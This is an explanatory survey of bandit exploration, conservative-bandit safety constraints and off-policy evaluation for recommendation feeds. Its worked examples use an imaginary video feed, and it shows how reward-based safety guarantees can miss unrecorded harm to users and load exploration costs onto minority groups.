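# Off-policy evaluation and the safety of exploration in online learning systems

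## Exploration, logged data and what a reward leaves out

Recommendation feeds, search engines and advertising systems learn from their users. The system displays an item, records how the user responded, and adjusts its later choices. It gets no response to items it never displays, so operators often reserve some space for items that rank lower or whose value is uncertain. Exploration means showing an item partly to learn its value, even though another looks better on current evidence. Bandit theory is the mathematics of how to explore. Off-policy evaluation, the companion branch of statistics, uses data collected under an older rule for choosing items to estimate the reward a new rule would produce.

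Both fields offer guarantees of "safety", but most of these guarantees concern the reward, which is the recorded number that the system tries to raise, such as clicks or completed views. This number may not reflect harm to people at all.

The name "bandit" comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. According to *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024), though, the problem was first motivated by the design of "ethical" medical trials, which would yield useful data while keeping harm to patients low. In such a trial the reward is the patient's response to treatment, so a method that earns a high reward also treats patients well. Designers of online feeds later used the same mathematics with clicks as the reward instead of health.

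### One user, one item, one response

*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) applies the contextual bandit, the model that most of this literature uses, to a news module on Yahoo's front page. When a user arrives, the system has some information about her and about each article in the current pool (the context), and it displays one article. It observes the reward for that article (1 for a click, 0 for none) but not how she would have responded to the others, and it updates its estimates before the next user arrives.

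The problem is hard because those responses are missing. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains that if a system observed the reward of every option at each step, it could do well by always taking the option with the best record.

### How a system gets stuck

A greedy system always picks the item with the best record and never explores, even though it gets feedback only on the items it shows. Suppose it has tried two items once each, and the worse item got a click while the better one didn't. The better item's observed click rate is now zero. The worse item's observed rate will fall towards its true rate, but that is above zero, so the system never shows the better item again.

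More data may not help a system find the best option. In *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) simulated three options with success rates of 90%, 80% and 70%. Their greedy system always chose the option with the highest estimated success rate, and assumed 50% for any option it had not tried. If the 70% option succeeds on its first two trials, its estimate rises above 50% and then settles near 70%. Because this is still higher than the 50% assumed for the untried options, the system keeps choosing the worst of the three, and further trials reinforce the choice. Over 10,000 simulated runs of 1,000 steps each, the greedy system's average loss per step did not fall to zero.

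Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out when this happens in general. They call the trap a decoy, meaning a false set of item values that is correct for the one item the system keeps showing and makes that item look best. Since the system shows only that item, nothing it observes can contradict the false values. If a decoy exists, some starting data give a greedy system a positive chance of getting stuck forever, and its expected loss then grows in proportion to time. That chance may be very small, and their theorem gives only a weak lower bound on it.

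There are exceptions that matter for feeds. Slivkins and colleagues find that a varied stream of users can make a greedy system work, because the system shows different items to different users and so gets the comparisons it would otherwise lack. This works when the reward follows a simple formula in the users' features, and often fails otherwise. A large catalogue can also help. Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020) show in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* that a greedy system with very many items explores without being designed to, because it moves on to another item when one performs poorly. In their simulations, it beat a standard exploring method. The two-item example therefore does not settle how much deliberate exploration a large video service needs.

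### Three rules for choosing who sees the uncertain item

Russo and colleagues also give a case with three options, which can stand for three videos. The feed has shown videos A and B 1,000 times each and video C five times. Viewers completed A 600 times, B 400 times and C twice. B and C have the same observed rate, 40%, but B's true rate is almost certainly close to that figure and C's could be nearly anything. For simplicity, treat all users as alike. The chance that the next user sees each video then depends on the rule:

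| Rule | Video A | Video B | Video C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Epsilon-greedy, with ε = 10% | 93.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Upper confidence bound | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Thompson sampling | 82% | about 0% | 18% |

**Epsilon-greedy** shows the video that looks best so far with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one at random. At ε = 10%, one user in 30 gets C, regardless of her tastes or how little data there is on C. Another user in 30 gets B, although showing B again adds almost no information. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) classes this as forced exploration, in contrast to adaptive rules that respond to the data. Unless the operator lowers ε over time, the random picks continue at the same rate indefinitely.

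**Upper confidence bound** adds a margin for uncertainty to each video's observed completion rate and shows the video with the highest sum. A common margin is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the total number of showings so far and n is the number for that video. After 2,005 showings, the sums are 0.72 for A, 0.52 for B and 2.14 for C. C's sum exceeds 1, the highest possible completion rate, because C has been shown only five times and so has a large margin. That margin means the next user gets C, regardless of who they are. If viewers keep completing C 40% of the time, about 140 users in a row will get it before A's sum is the highest again.

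**Thompson sampling** uses the evidence on each video to form a probability distribution over its true completion rate. For each user, the system draws one rate per video from these distributions and shows the video with the highest draw. If all rates are assumed equally likely at the start, the draws for A nearly always fall between 57% and 63%, while those for C range from about 12% to 78%. The system therefore shows C to 18% of users, which is also the probability, given the evidence so far, that C has the highest true rate. After 20 more showings at a 40% completion rate, C's chance of being shown would drop to about 2%.

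Li and colleagues' version of upper confidence bound computes its margin from the features of both the user and the article. The margin is widest when few earlier viewers of the article resembled the current user, so the system explores more on users with unusual profiles. It can learn the most about these users, but its predictions are also worst for them.

Under all of these rules, the user who sees C takes a risk for the benefit of others. Slivkins and colleagues note that exploration can be wasteful and risky for the current user, and arguably unfair, since it mainly benefits future users.

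### What the log holds

A policy is a rule that gives each available item a probability of being shown to a given user. Some other terms are easiest to understand through an imaginary feed with invented figures.

The feed fills 1,000,000 slots a day. Its established ranking system fills 950,000 of them, and the other 50,000 go to 100 new videos, which the feed places at random, showing each one 500 times. The ranking system is the baseline policy, meaning the system already in use, which sets the standard for acceptable performance. The logging policy is whatever policy was running when the data were recorded. Before the experiment began, that was the baseline alone, and since then it has been the mixture of ranking and random placement.

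The propensity of a recorded showing is the probability that the logging policy would show that item. If each slot has a 5% chance of going to a new video, chosen uniformly from 100, each new video has a propensity of 0.0005, or one in 2,000. Off-policy evaluation depends on these probabilities. Epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling produce them by randomizing their choices, but upper confidence bound usually chooses deterministically, so the item it shows has a propensity of 1 and every other item has a propensity of 0.

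The support is the set of items that the logging policy had some chance of showing. In *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025) define "novel" items as those outside the support. The 100 new videos were novel in this sense until the feed began to place them, so the old log held no responses to them. Random placement brings them into the support, but it requires showing them to people.

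Regret, the usual measure of this loss, is the total reward a system misses over time compared with always showing the best item for each user. In the three-video example, if C's true completion rate is 40%, showing it 140 times in place of A loses 28 completed views on average. If the true rate is 70%, a greedy system that never shows C loses an average of 0.1 completed views per user, and its regret passes 28 after 280 users. Exploration adds a small regret now to reduce the total later. Regret measures only the recorded reward.

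Viewers of the feed complete 40% of the videos that the baseline places and 30% of the new ones. That makes 380,000 plus 15,000 completed views, or 39.5% of all slots. The baseline alone would have reached 40%, so the exploring feed keeps 98.75% of the baseline's reward.

Suppose also that some videos cause unrecorded harm, a bad effect on a user that neither the reward nor any other logged signal captures. For example, a viewer might watch a clip about extreme dieting to the end and then eat less for a month. Suppose such harm occurs once in 10,000 baseline showings and once in 200 showings of new videos, which nobody has vetted yet. If the baseline filled every slot, the feed would cause 100 such harms a day. With exploration it causes 345, of which 95 come from the baseline and 250 from the new videos. Harm more than triples while the average reward falls by half a percentage point, and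 an analyst with the complete log could detect only the fall in reward.

### Three meanings of "safe"

Is this feed safe? The literature gives the word at least three meanings, and the feed passes or fails according to which one applies.

**Total reward stays near the baseline.** The conservative constraint formalizes this by requiring that total reward never fall below a set fraction of what the baseline would have earned. Kiyohara and colleagues similarly require a new policy's average reward to exceed a threshold with high probability. In their test, they set the threshold at 95% of the logging policy's reward. They say a large drop may damage business metrics. The imaginary feed, at 98.75%, would meet a 95% threshold.

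**Every choice clears a threshold.** Khezeli and Bitar (2019), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, require that at each step the expected reward of the chosen option be at least b, with probability at least 1 − δ. If b is 38%, which is 95% of the baseline's rate, the feed fails because its new videos average 30%. Khezeli and Bitar show that a system that meets this threshold at every step also meets the 95% requirement on the total, provided that the sum of the permitted error probabilities stays small enough over time. A system can meet the requirement on the total without meeting the threshold at every step, because good past results build up what *Probably Anytime-Safe Stochastic Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2023) calls a "budget reservoir", which the system can draw on for poor choices later. The same paper points out that the per-step rule, with a fixed δ, still allows about δT violations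 in T steps. At δ = 1%, a feed that fills a million slots a day could violate the threshold 10,000 times a day.

Some versions of the per-choice rule protect individual users more directly. *Fiduciary Bandits* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2019) forbids a system to recommend anything that its information shows to be worse, in expected reward, than what the user would get alone. That is a duty to each user, but the system may still recommend items that could be worse if its information doesn't show that they are. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) adds a second measured quantity, a cost, and keeps its expected value under a ceiling at every step. *Safety by Design* (2026) keeps the actual cost in each round under the ceiling with high probability. This is the most promising of the per-choice rules for protecting users, but somebody has to define the cost, measure it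 and set the ceiling, and no such measurement covers the dieting viewer's month.

Most people outside the field would take "safe" to mean that **no harm comes to the user**. Robotics researchers use "safe exploration" in a similar sense. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that limits the probability of catastrophic failures while a system learns to navigate, walk or handle objects. Sensors can register a fall or a collision, and a learning system can use that signal, but harm to a viewer usually happens after the session has ended.

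*AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes social media as constantly experimenting on people without institutional checks to prevent harm, whereas medicine has had frameworks such as the Nuremberg Code of 1947 and the Belmont Report of 1979. *Exploring or Exploiting?*, by Bird, Barocas and colleagues, raises ethical questions specifically about systems that experiment on users autonomously.

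In a clinical trial, the meanings of "safe" can coincide because the reward is the patient's health. Khezeli and Bitar present their per-step floor as a way to keep each patient's expected response close to that of the best known treatment. In a feed, the meanings differ even when exploration succeeds commercially. If viewers in the example completed 45% of the new videos and the other figures stayed the same, the average reward would rise to 40.25%, above the baseline, but the feed would still cause 345 harms a day. Each choice would also clear the 38% floor if every new video's completion rate were close to 45%.

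## Theorems that limit the reward lost to exploration

Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* (1985) that an algorithm that learns well in every environment must show each inferior item about log T times in T impressions (an impression is one showing of one item). An algorithm learns well if its expected regret grows more slowly than any power of T, whatever the items' true values. Greedy systems don't meet this condition because they can get stuck showing an inferior item.

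Suppose viewers of the imaginary feed complete its established video 40% of the time and a new one 30% of the time. The feed must then show the new video at least (ln T)/D times in T impressions, where D measures how fast responses to a 30% video become distinguishable from responses to a 40% video. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.6), or 0.0216. The minimum is about 640 showings in a million impressions, and it rises by about 107 for every tenfold increase in traffic. The theorem concerns the limit of very large T, so these figures are only a guide.

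The proof compares two possible worlds. In the first, the new video's true rate is 30%, and the system gives up on it after N showings. In the second, the true rate is slightly above 40%, but the first N viewers happen to respond like viewers of a 30% video, which has a probability of roughly e^(−ND). Giving up on the video in the second world loses reward proportional to T, so the system learns well there only if that probability has fallen to about 1/T. Setting e^(−ND) equal to 1/T gives N = (ln T)/D.

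Exploration loses the most completed views on videos that are almost as good as the best one. In a million impressions, a video with a 39% completion rate must be shown about 66,000 times, which loses 660 completed views, while one with a 5% rate must be shown about 42 times, which loses 15. The number of showings depends only on completions. If the 30% video also causes the unrecorded dieting harm once in 200 showings, its 640 showings cause about three cases.

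### What a regret bound covers

Lai and Robbins proved a lower bound on regret, and other theorems give upper bounds for particular algorithms. With K items and T impressions, versions of the upper confidence bound rule (UCB) lose at most about √(KT), up to logarithmic factors, whatever the items are worth. This is larger than log T because it covers the worst case for each T, where the best item's advantage is too small to detect in T impressions but large enough to add up over them. With 100 items and 100 million impressions, √(KT) is 100,000 completed views, or one per thousand impressions. The loss per impression shrinks towards zero as T grows.

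A regret bound benefits the operator rather than individual users, because it limits the total loss over all users and guarantees nothing to any one of them. It also doesn't limit when the loss occurs, and most of it tends to come early, when the system has the least data. Because regret is measured against the best item, a feed with an excellent regret bound can still earn much less reward in its first weeks than the old system did.

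### A budget for exploration

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, addressed that last problem. They imagine a company called Zonlex that earns money from clicks on its website and cannot afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any time. Their constraint is that after every impression t,

total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t,

where μ₀ is the baseline's expected reward per impression and α is the fraction the company is willing to lose. The constraint counts expected rewards, so a run of bad luck with good items does not violate it.

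The budget is the left side minus the right. In the imaginary feed μ₀ is 0.40, and with a 5% allowance the feed must average at least 0.38, so each baseline impression adds 0.02 to the budget. An impression of a video that nobody completes subtracts 0.38, and the system has to allow for this worst case because it has no data on a new video. Nineteen baseline impressions are therefore needed to cover one exploratory impression.

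Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, goes through four steps for each impression:

1. From each video's record so far, compute a range that contains its true completion rate with high probability.
2. Pick the video whose range has the highest upper end, as ordinary UCB does.
3. Work out the lowest plausible budget if the system shows that video. Count every past impression, and this one, at the lower end of the relevant video's range, and subtract 0.38 per impression.
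4. Show the video if the result is zero or more. Otherwise show the baseline's choice.

On the first day, the feed shows 19 baseline videos and gives the 20th slot to a new one. Step 3 revalues past impressions each time, so a new video that performs well restores part of the budget it used earlier. But with Wu and colleagues' simplest range, one new video and 99% confidence, the lower end of the range stays at zero until the video has been shown about 520 times at a 30% completion rate. Until then, the algorithm counts a shortfall of 0.38 per showing, though the true shortfall is 0.08. It therefore needs almost 9,900 baseline impressions to offset those 520 showings, though about 2,100 would offset the true shortfall.

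An obvious alternative that Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst shows only the baseline until the budget can cover UCB's worst possible loss over the whole run, then switches permanently to UCB. Each baseline impression adds only αμ₀ to the budget, so building it up takes about √(KT)/(αμ₀) impressions. If the baseline is much worse than the best item, the feed loses reward on each of those impressions. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors and uses 100 items, 100 million impressions and the feed's αμ₀ of 0.02.

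| Method | Worst-case regret | Completed views lost |
|---|---|---|
| UCB without a constraint | √(KT) | 100,000 |
| BudgetFirst | √(KT)/(αμ₀) | 5,000,000 |
| Conservative UCB | √(KT) + K/(αμ₀) | 105,000 |

BudgetFirst multiplies the regret by 50 because it builds up a reserve for a loss that grows with the length of the run, and it learns nothing while doing so. Conservative UCB builds up only enough reserve for the next risky impression and learns from each one, so it adds a separate term to the regret instead of multiplying it. Omitting the logarithmic factor makes this added term look too small here, because the full factor applies to it and only the factor's square root applies to the first term.

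Wu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Conservative UCB meets the constraint at every moment and stays within the regret bound. A more detailed version of the bound shows that the constraint adds little regret when the baseline is close to the best item, because falling back on it loses little reward, and adds none when the baseline is the best item. The algorithm also works when the operator does not know μ₀. It then estimates the baseline's rate too and uses the upper end of the estimated range where the constraint requires it. The regret bound remains of the same order.

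They also show that the added term is unavoidable. If T is large enough, any algorithm that meets the constraint in every environment must, in some environment, lose at least K/(51.5 × αμ₀) or √(KT)/7.2, whichever is larger. Conservative UCB is therefore within constant and logarithmic factors of the best possible worst-case regret. The lower bound holds even if the constraint applies only at the end of the run, so requiring it at every moment increases the worst-case regret by at most those factors. In their simulations, however, Unbalanced MOSS, which is free to break the constraint early on, had clearly lower regret.

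These results all assume that each item has a fixed average reward. Wu and colleagues have a similar algorithm for rewards that may change in any way, as a news story's appeal might, but the bound on its added loss grows with 1/(αμ₀)² instead of 1/(αμ₀). For the feed, that factor is 2,500 instead of 50. Wu and colleagues could not tell whether the problem is that much harder or their analysis is too loose.

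### When items share features

Conservative UCB learns about each video separately, which is slow for a large catalogue. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) instead assumes that expected reward is a weighted sum of features of the user and the item. Every impression then gives information about the weights, and so about other items. The paper's algorithm, CLUCB, keeps a set of weights that fit the data and picks the item that has the highest expected reward under the most favourable weights in the set. It shows that item only if the constraint would hold under the least favourable weights.

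In their theorem, the regret added by the safety constraint does not grow with T, because CLUCB falls back on the baseline only a finite number of times. With four features, αμ₀ at 0.02 and the constants for noise and scale set to 1, the bound in the proof is still about 18 million fallbacks before logarithmic factors, or about 18 days of the imaginary feed. Progress was much faster in simulations by Kazerouni and colleagues, which used 100 items with four features each and the tenth-best item as the baseline. Within 40,000 steps, CLUCB's regret per step was approaching that of the unconstrained version. In the first 1,000 steps, CLUCB never broke the constraint, while the unconstrained version broke it often, especially when the allowance was small.

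Much of Conservative UCB's caution is unnecessary. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) simulated a version that could check the constraint against the true values, and its regret was almost the same as ordinary UCB's. Most of the lost reward therefore came from pessimistic estimates of the budget, such as deducting 0.38 for a video that really loses 0.08, and little came from the constraint itself. To estimate the budget, they instead used the total reward the system had actually received, minus a margin for luck, rather than adding up a pessimistic value for every past choice. They also changed what happened when the most promising item was too risky. Their algorithm chose the most promising item that passed the test, and used the baseline only if none did.

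In a simulation with ten items, a 5% allowance and a million steps, the first change alone cut regret by 43%, the second by 12%, and the two together by more than 51%. Garcelon and colleagues reported these figures for the one problem out of 70 where their method had the smallest advantage. Their theorem does not show an improvement of that size, because the older algorithm was already near the worst-case limit for separate items.

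They also loosened the constraint so that it applies only at checkpoints, reasoning that a manager may look at performance every few days. When the checkpoints are far enough apart, the constraint adds nothing to the regret bound. This is worse for users, because the system can fall further below the baseline between checkpoints as long as it can recover by the next one.

### When one choice changes the next

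Bandit models assume that the system's earlier actions don't affect later impressions. On a real feed, a video can change what the viewer wants next, or whether she comes back. Reinforcement learning models this with states that depend on earlier actions, which makes the budget harder to define. In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020), an action can look safe for one step but lead to a state from which the system can no longer meet the constraint. Returning to the baseline may not restore the budget, because the baseline now starts from a worse state than it would have reached on its own.

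Garcelon and colleagues considered four versions of the constraint. One compares the long-run average rewards of policies, which reveal too little about performance over a finite time. Another compares the rewards actually received, but this version is impossible to guarantee because even the best policy can earn low rewards by chance. A third averages over everything the learning algorithm might have done, which would be reasonable, but the system observes only one history and cannot estimate that average well. They chose the fourth, which compares the expected reward of the sequence of policies the system actually ran with the expected reward of running the baseline from the start. Their algorithm proposes an optimistic policy for each episode, tests it against this constraint under pessimistic assumptions, and runs the baseline for that episode if the test fails.

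The analysis assumes that the process is ergodic, which here means that under any policy the system gets from any state to any other in finite expected time. This assumption fails if a user closes her account for good or someone is permanently injured. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the irreversible outcomes for which a safety guarantee would matter most.

### A floor under every impression

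A stricter rule replaces the budget with a constraint on every round. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires the chosen action's expected reward to be at least (1 − α) times the baseline's in each round. Khezeli and Bitar's per-step rule also applies in every round but uses a fixed threshold. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) extends per-round constraints to a network of agents that all take the same action in a round while each observes its own reward.

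In the feed, every video would need an expected completion rate of at least 38%. Good past results can no longer offset a risky choice, so a video that the system has no information about cannot qualify. The system can learn only through items whose features resemble those of items it already has data on, because it can then put a useful lower limit on their value in advance. This works better for a dose or a price, which an operator can change by a small amount, than for a catalogue of very different videos.

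The rule's effect depends on what counts as the action. Suppose the feed fills each slot by lottery, with a 95% chance of a baseline video and a 5% chance of an unknown one. Even if nobody completes the unknown video, the lottery's expected reward is 0.95 × 0.40, or exactly 0.38. If the rule applies to the lottery, it permits one exploratory impression in 20, just as the budget did, and the user who draws the unknown video is no better protected than before.

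### Results from 2025 and 2026

A percentage allowance permits a large total loss when traffic is heavy. At 5%, the feed may lose 20,000 completed views in a million impressions. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) instead limits the expected total loss, relative to the baseline, to an amount that grows only with the logarithm of time. The logarithm of a million is about 14, so this limit is much tighter unless the constants are very large. The paper's setting also resembles a feed page, since the system shows several items at once and observes the response to each. Müller and colleagues had already obtained a constant limit for a related problem in 2025.

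These results hold only if the baseline already covers the items. Müller and colleagues assume that the baseline gives every action a positive probability, and *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* relies on similar coverage to learn from the baseline's own impressions. An operator whose baseline never shows new videos would first have to add them to it, and the resulting loss would count as part of the baseline.

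Operators may also be unsure what their baseline earns, for instance because the audience has changed. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) tests the difference between the new choice and the baseline directly, so errors common to both can cancel. In its linear simulations, this made the system fall back on the baseline less often.

The most developed of the recent results concerns systems that show a user two items and record only which one she prefers. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) showed that using CLUCB's budget test in these systems can lead to regret that grows in proportion to time, even when the baseline's value is known exactly. The test requires the items' overall level of value, but a preference reveals only the difference between two items. The paper therefore scores each item by its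 probability of beating the best item available, which depends only on differences. When its algorithm falls back on the baseline, it pairs the baseline's item with one chosen for exploration, so that it keeps learning. For the linear case, the paper proved that the regret added by caution does not grow with time.

In their linear simulation, with 50 items and a 5% allowance, the unconstrained algorithm stayed below the required 95% of the baseline's score for about the first 100 rounds and fell as low as 83.9%. The conservative version never fell below 99.1%, but it had 1.39 times the regret. Deb and colleagues shrank the conservative algorithm's confidence ranges to a twentieth of the width that the theorem requires, and they say that the safety in the simulations is empirical. Their constraint also counts only the better of the two items. A pair that contains the baseline's item always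 passes, however bad the other item is, so the user's protection depends on a good alternative being on the screen. They list as open problems a version that would protect every displayed pair and lower bounds on the regret that caution adds.

### Who pays, and when

The budget in these theorems is calculated across all users, so good service to some can permit bad service to others. Suppose the imaginary feed runs its baseline alone for 19 days. It then has a budget of 380,000 completed views, so it could fill the whole twentieth day with videos that nobody completes and still satisfy the constraint. Conservative UCB would not normally do this, since it drops bad videos once it has learned about them, but the constraint would allow it. The users on the twentieth day would not benefit from the good service that other people received earlier.

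A small overall loss can also include a much larger loss for one group. Suppose a tenth of the feed's impressions go to speakers of a minority language, and all 50,000 of the day's exploratory impressions go to them, perhaps because the system is least certain about their tastes. Half of their impressions are then exploratory, and their completion rate falls to 35%, an eighth below the baseline. The feed as a whole still keeps 98.75% of its reward.

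In *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) found that, in the linear model, the presence of a majority can lower the reward a minority receives from the same learning system, and that in a certain sense no algorithm can avoid this in every case. In *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, Baek and Farias (2021) found that algorithms with the lowest possible regret impose the losses from exploration on the groups that are already worst off, when possible.

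Lai and Robbins's formula shows why. Suppose a new video has a 30% completion rate and could be shown to two groups with a million impressions each. The first group has an alternative with a 40% completion rate, but the second has only one at 31%, perhaps because few videos exist in its language. Ruling out the new video would take about 640 showings in the first group and 59,000 in the second. The second group's data also rules it out for the first, so a system that minimizes total regret never shows it to the first group. The second group bears the whole loss, about 590 completed views.

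Baek and Farias also derived policies that divide the regret from exploration fairly among groups, using the Nash bargaining solution, a rule from economics for dividing gains between parties. These policies raise total regret only slightly. An operator could instead keep a separate budget for each group, which would have revealed the minority's 35% at once. Conservative UCB would then incur its added regret again for each group, and someone would have to decide which groups get a budget.

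### Rare large losses

Most regret bounds apply to the average over many hypothetical runs, but a service runs only once. Fan and Glynn (2021) proved in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* that when an algorithm is tuned to reach Lai and Robbins's minimum, its regret has a very heavy tail. The probability that regret exceeds x falls only about as fast as 1/x, until x approaches the length of the run. In a typical bad run, the best item gets poor responses the first few times it is shown, and the algorithm then rarely shows it for a very long time.

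Expected regret barely reflects this because a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million completed views adds only one view to it. If constants are ignored, a company that runs 10,000 separate learning systems, for different countries and page types, should still expect about one of them to lose on the order of 10,000 views. Fan and Glynn also found that these tuned algorithms can do much worse than predicted when the assumed distribution of rewards is even slightly wrong.

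More exploration makes the tail of the regret distribution lighter, and Fan and Glynn worked out by how much. A system that explores more therefore has fewer disastrous runs but shows inferior items more often in ordinary ones. The conservative algorithms avoid part of this problem, since their constraint holds with probability 1 − δ and the operator can make δ small, though this widens the confidence ranges and slows learning. If δ is 1%, ten of a company's 1,000 such systems could still break the constraint, and the theorem doesn't limit how far below the baseline those ten might fall.

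### How much of the cost is avoidable

Defenders of these guarantees can answer that most people use a feed more than once. If exploration falls at random on 5% of impressions, someone who watches 1,000 videos gets about 50 exploratory ones and would rarely get more than 65. Her completion rate stays close to the average, and she benefits from what the system learns. This is a good answer for lost completions, which are small and add up, provided the randomization is even, but it doesn't work for occasional visitors or for harm that a single video can cause.

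Slivkins and colleagues found that a feed with varied users may not need to explore deliberately. Raghavan and colleagues showed that when users vary enough, a greedy algorithm does nearly as well as any algorithm could on the same problem, with regret of at most about T^(1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. At 100 million impressions, that is a few hundred completed views, compared with 10,000 for √T. This doesn't contradict Lai and Robbins's minimum, which assumes that showing one item reveals nothing about another.

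The result requires the reward to be linear in the features and users to vary enough in every feature that matters. A service can check the second condition in its own data more easily than the first. A new video with a property no earlier video had fails both conditions, because past responses contain no information about that property. The operator has to show such a video to someone, rely on a judgement made before release, or leave it out.

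## Theorems that predict a policy's reward from logged data

Conservative algorithms limit the loss while a system tries new items on its users. Off-policy evaluation happens before anyone deploys the new policy.

Suppose the operator of the imaginary feed wants to know what would happen if every slot went to N, one of the 100 new videos. Only about 500 of a day's million impressions showed N. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) uses those 500 to estimate the result for the whole day. It multiplies each recorded reward by an importance weight, which is the new policy's probability of showing the item divided by the propensity, and then averages over all impressions. The new policy shows N with probability 1 and the old one showed it with probability 0.0005, so each showing of N has a weight of 2,000. Every other impression has a weight of zero. If 275 of the 500 viewers completed N, the estimated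 completion rate is 275 × 2,000 / 1,000,000, or 55%.

The proof that this works takes two lines. For a given user, let h(a) be the logging policy's probability of showing item a, π(a) the new policy's probability, and q(a) the expected reward. Then

expected weighted reward = Σ h(a) × [π(a)/h(a)] × q(a)

= Σ π(a) × q(a).

The first line averages over the items that the logging policy might have shown. The h's cancel, leaving the new policy's expected reward. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many hypothetical logs. The proof doesn't depend on a theory of what users like. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021) credits the estimator to a 1952 paper on sampling by Horvitz and Thompson.

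The estimate from any single log can still be very wrong. In the first thousand impressions of the day, the feed will probably not show N, and the estimate will be zero. If it shows N once and the viewer completes it, the estimate is 200%. After a full day, if N's true completion rate is 55%, the estimate is typically off by about 3.3 percentage points.

### Trading bias for variance

Some of that error comes from the random assignment of slots. If N happens to get 540 showings instead of 500, and 55% of those viewers complete it, IPS gives 59.4%. **Self-normalisation** removes this error by dividing the weighted rewards by the sum of the weights instead of the number of impressions, which gives 55% again. This usually introduces a small bias, because the estimate is a ratio of two random quantities. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the variance can be much lower and that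 the estimate still converges to the true value as the log grows.

**Clipping** puts a ceiling on the weights. It helps when a few recorded rewards have far larger weights than the rest. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an imaginary trial in which most patients have a one-in-five chance of receiving a new treatment, but a small high-risk group has a chance of one in 1,000. Treated patients then have a weight of 5 in the first group and 1,000 in the second, so one recovery in the high-risk group can shift the whole estimate. A ceiling of 50 makes the estimate steadier, but it counts treated high-risk patients at a twentieth of their proper weight, so the estimate largely ignores the group for which the trial has the least information.

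*Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) analyses a softer version, which adds a small constant λ to every propensity so that no weight can exceed 1/λ. The analyst knows the propensities, so they can calculate how large the resulting bias might be. The paper's lower bound subtracts that amount.

The **doubly robust** estimator adds a model that predicts each item's reward. For every impression it takes the model's prediction for the new policy, then corrects it with the weighted error on the item that the feed actually showed:

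Σ π(a) × q̂(a) + w × (r − q̂(shown item)).

Here q̂ is the prediction, w the weight and r the recorded reward. If the model predicts 50% for N, the estimate starts at 50%, and the 275 completed and 225 abandoned views add a correction of five points. A bad model can increase the variance, but it doesn't bias the result when the propensities are correct, because the correction cancels its error on average. The model must be fitted on data other than the impressions used in the correction.

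The table compares the estimators after one day, assuming N's true completion rate is 55%. In the last row, half of the users complete N 90% of the time and the other half 20%, and the model can distinguish the two groups.

| Estimator | Average estimate | Typical error from chance |
|---|---|---|
| IPS | 55% | 3.3 points |
| Self-normalised | about 55% | 2.2 points |
| IPS with weights clipped at 1,000 | 27.5% | 1.7 points |
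| Doubly robust, model predicts 50% for everyone | 55% | 2.2 points |
| Doubly robust, model knows who likes N | 55% | 1.6 points |

Clipping looks terrible here because every useful weight is 2,000, so the ceiling halves all of them.

### When the estimates are valid

The analyst must know the propensities. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) takes this for granted, since whoever designs the logging policy sets the probabilities. But a software fault can make the actual probabilities differ from the intended ones. If a fault gave N twice its intended share of slots, the IPS estimate of the completion rate would be 110%. An analyst can catch this error by averaging the weights. The average should be about 1, but here it would be 2.

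The results of Waudby-Smith and colleagues apply to logs from Thompson sampling if analysts can calculate the probability of each choice, which is not always easy. They don't apply to logs from upper confidence bound rules, which don't randomize. When analysts have to estimate propensities from the log, the doubly robust estimator has a second advantage. Its bias then depends on the product of the error in the propensities and the error in the reward model, so the bias is small if either error is small.

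Every item that the new policy might show must also be in the support, or the log has no responses to reweight.

The third condition is that users' behaviour doesn't depend on what the system showed earlier, to them or to anyone else. Waudby-Smith and colleagues allow audiences and tastes to drift over time, as long as the system's own choices don't cause the drift. A real feed can easily violate this condition. The 500 people who saw N saw it once, among many other videos. If the feed filled every slot with N, the same people would see it repeatedly, and few would finish it the tenth time. The 55% applies to a feed in which one slot changes and everything around it stays the same. If the condition fails, the bounds of Waudby-Smith and colleagues still hold for a well-defined quantity, but that quantity depends on the choices the old policy happened to make.

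An analyst can account for how earlier choices affect the same user's later behavior by treating a whole session as one observation. The session's weight is then the product of the weights for each choice. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each of 20 choices, the product is about a million, and weights this large increase the variance of the estimate.

### A lower bound on the reward

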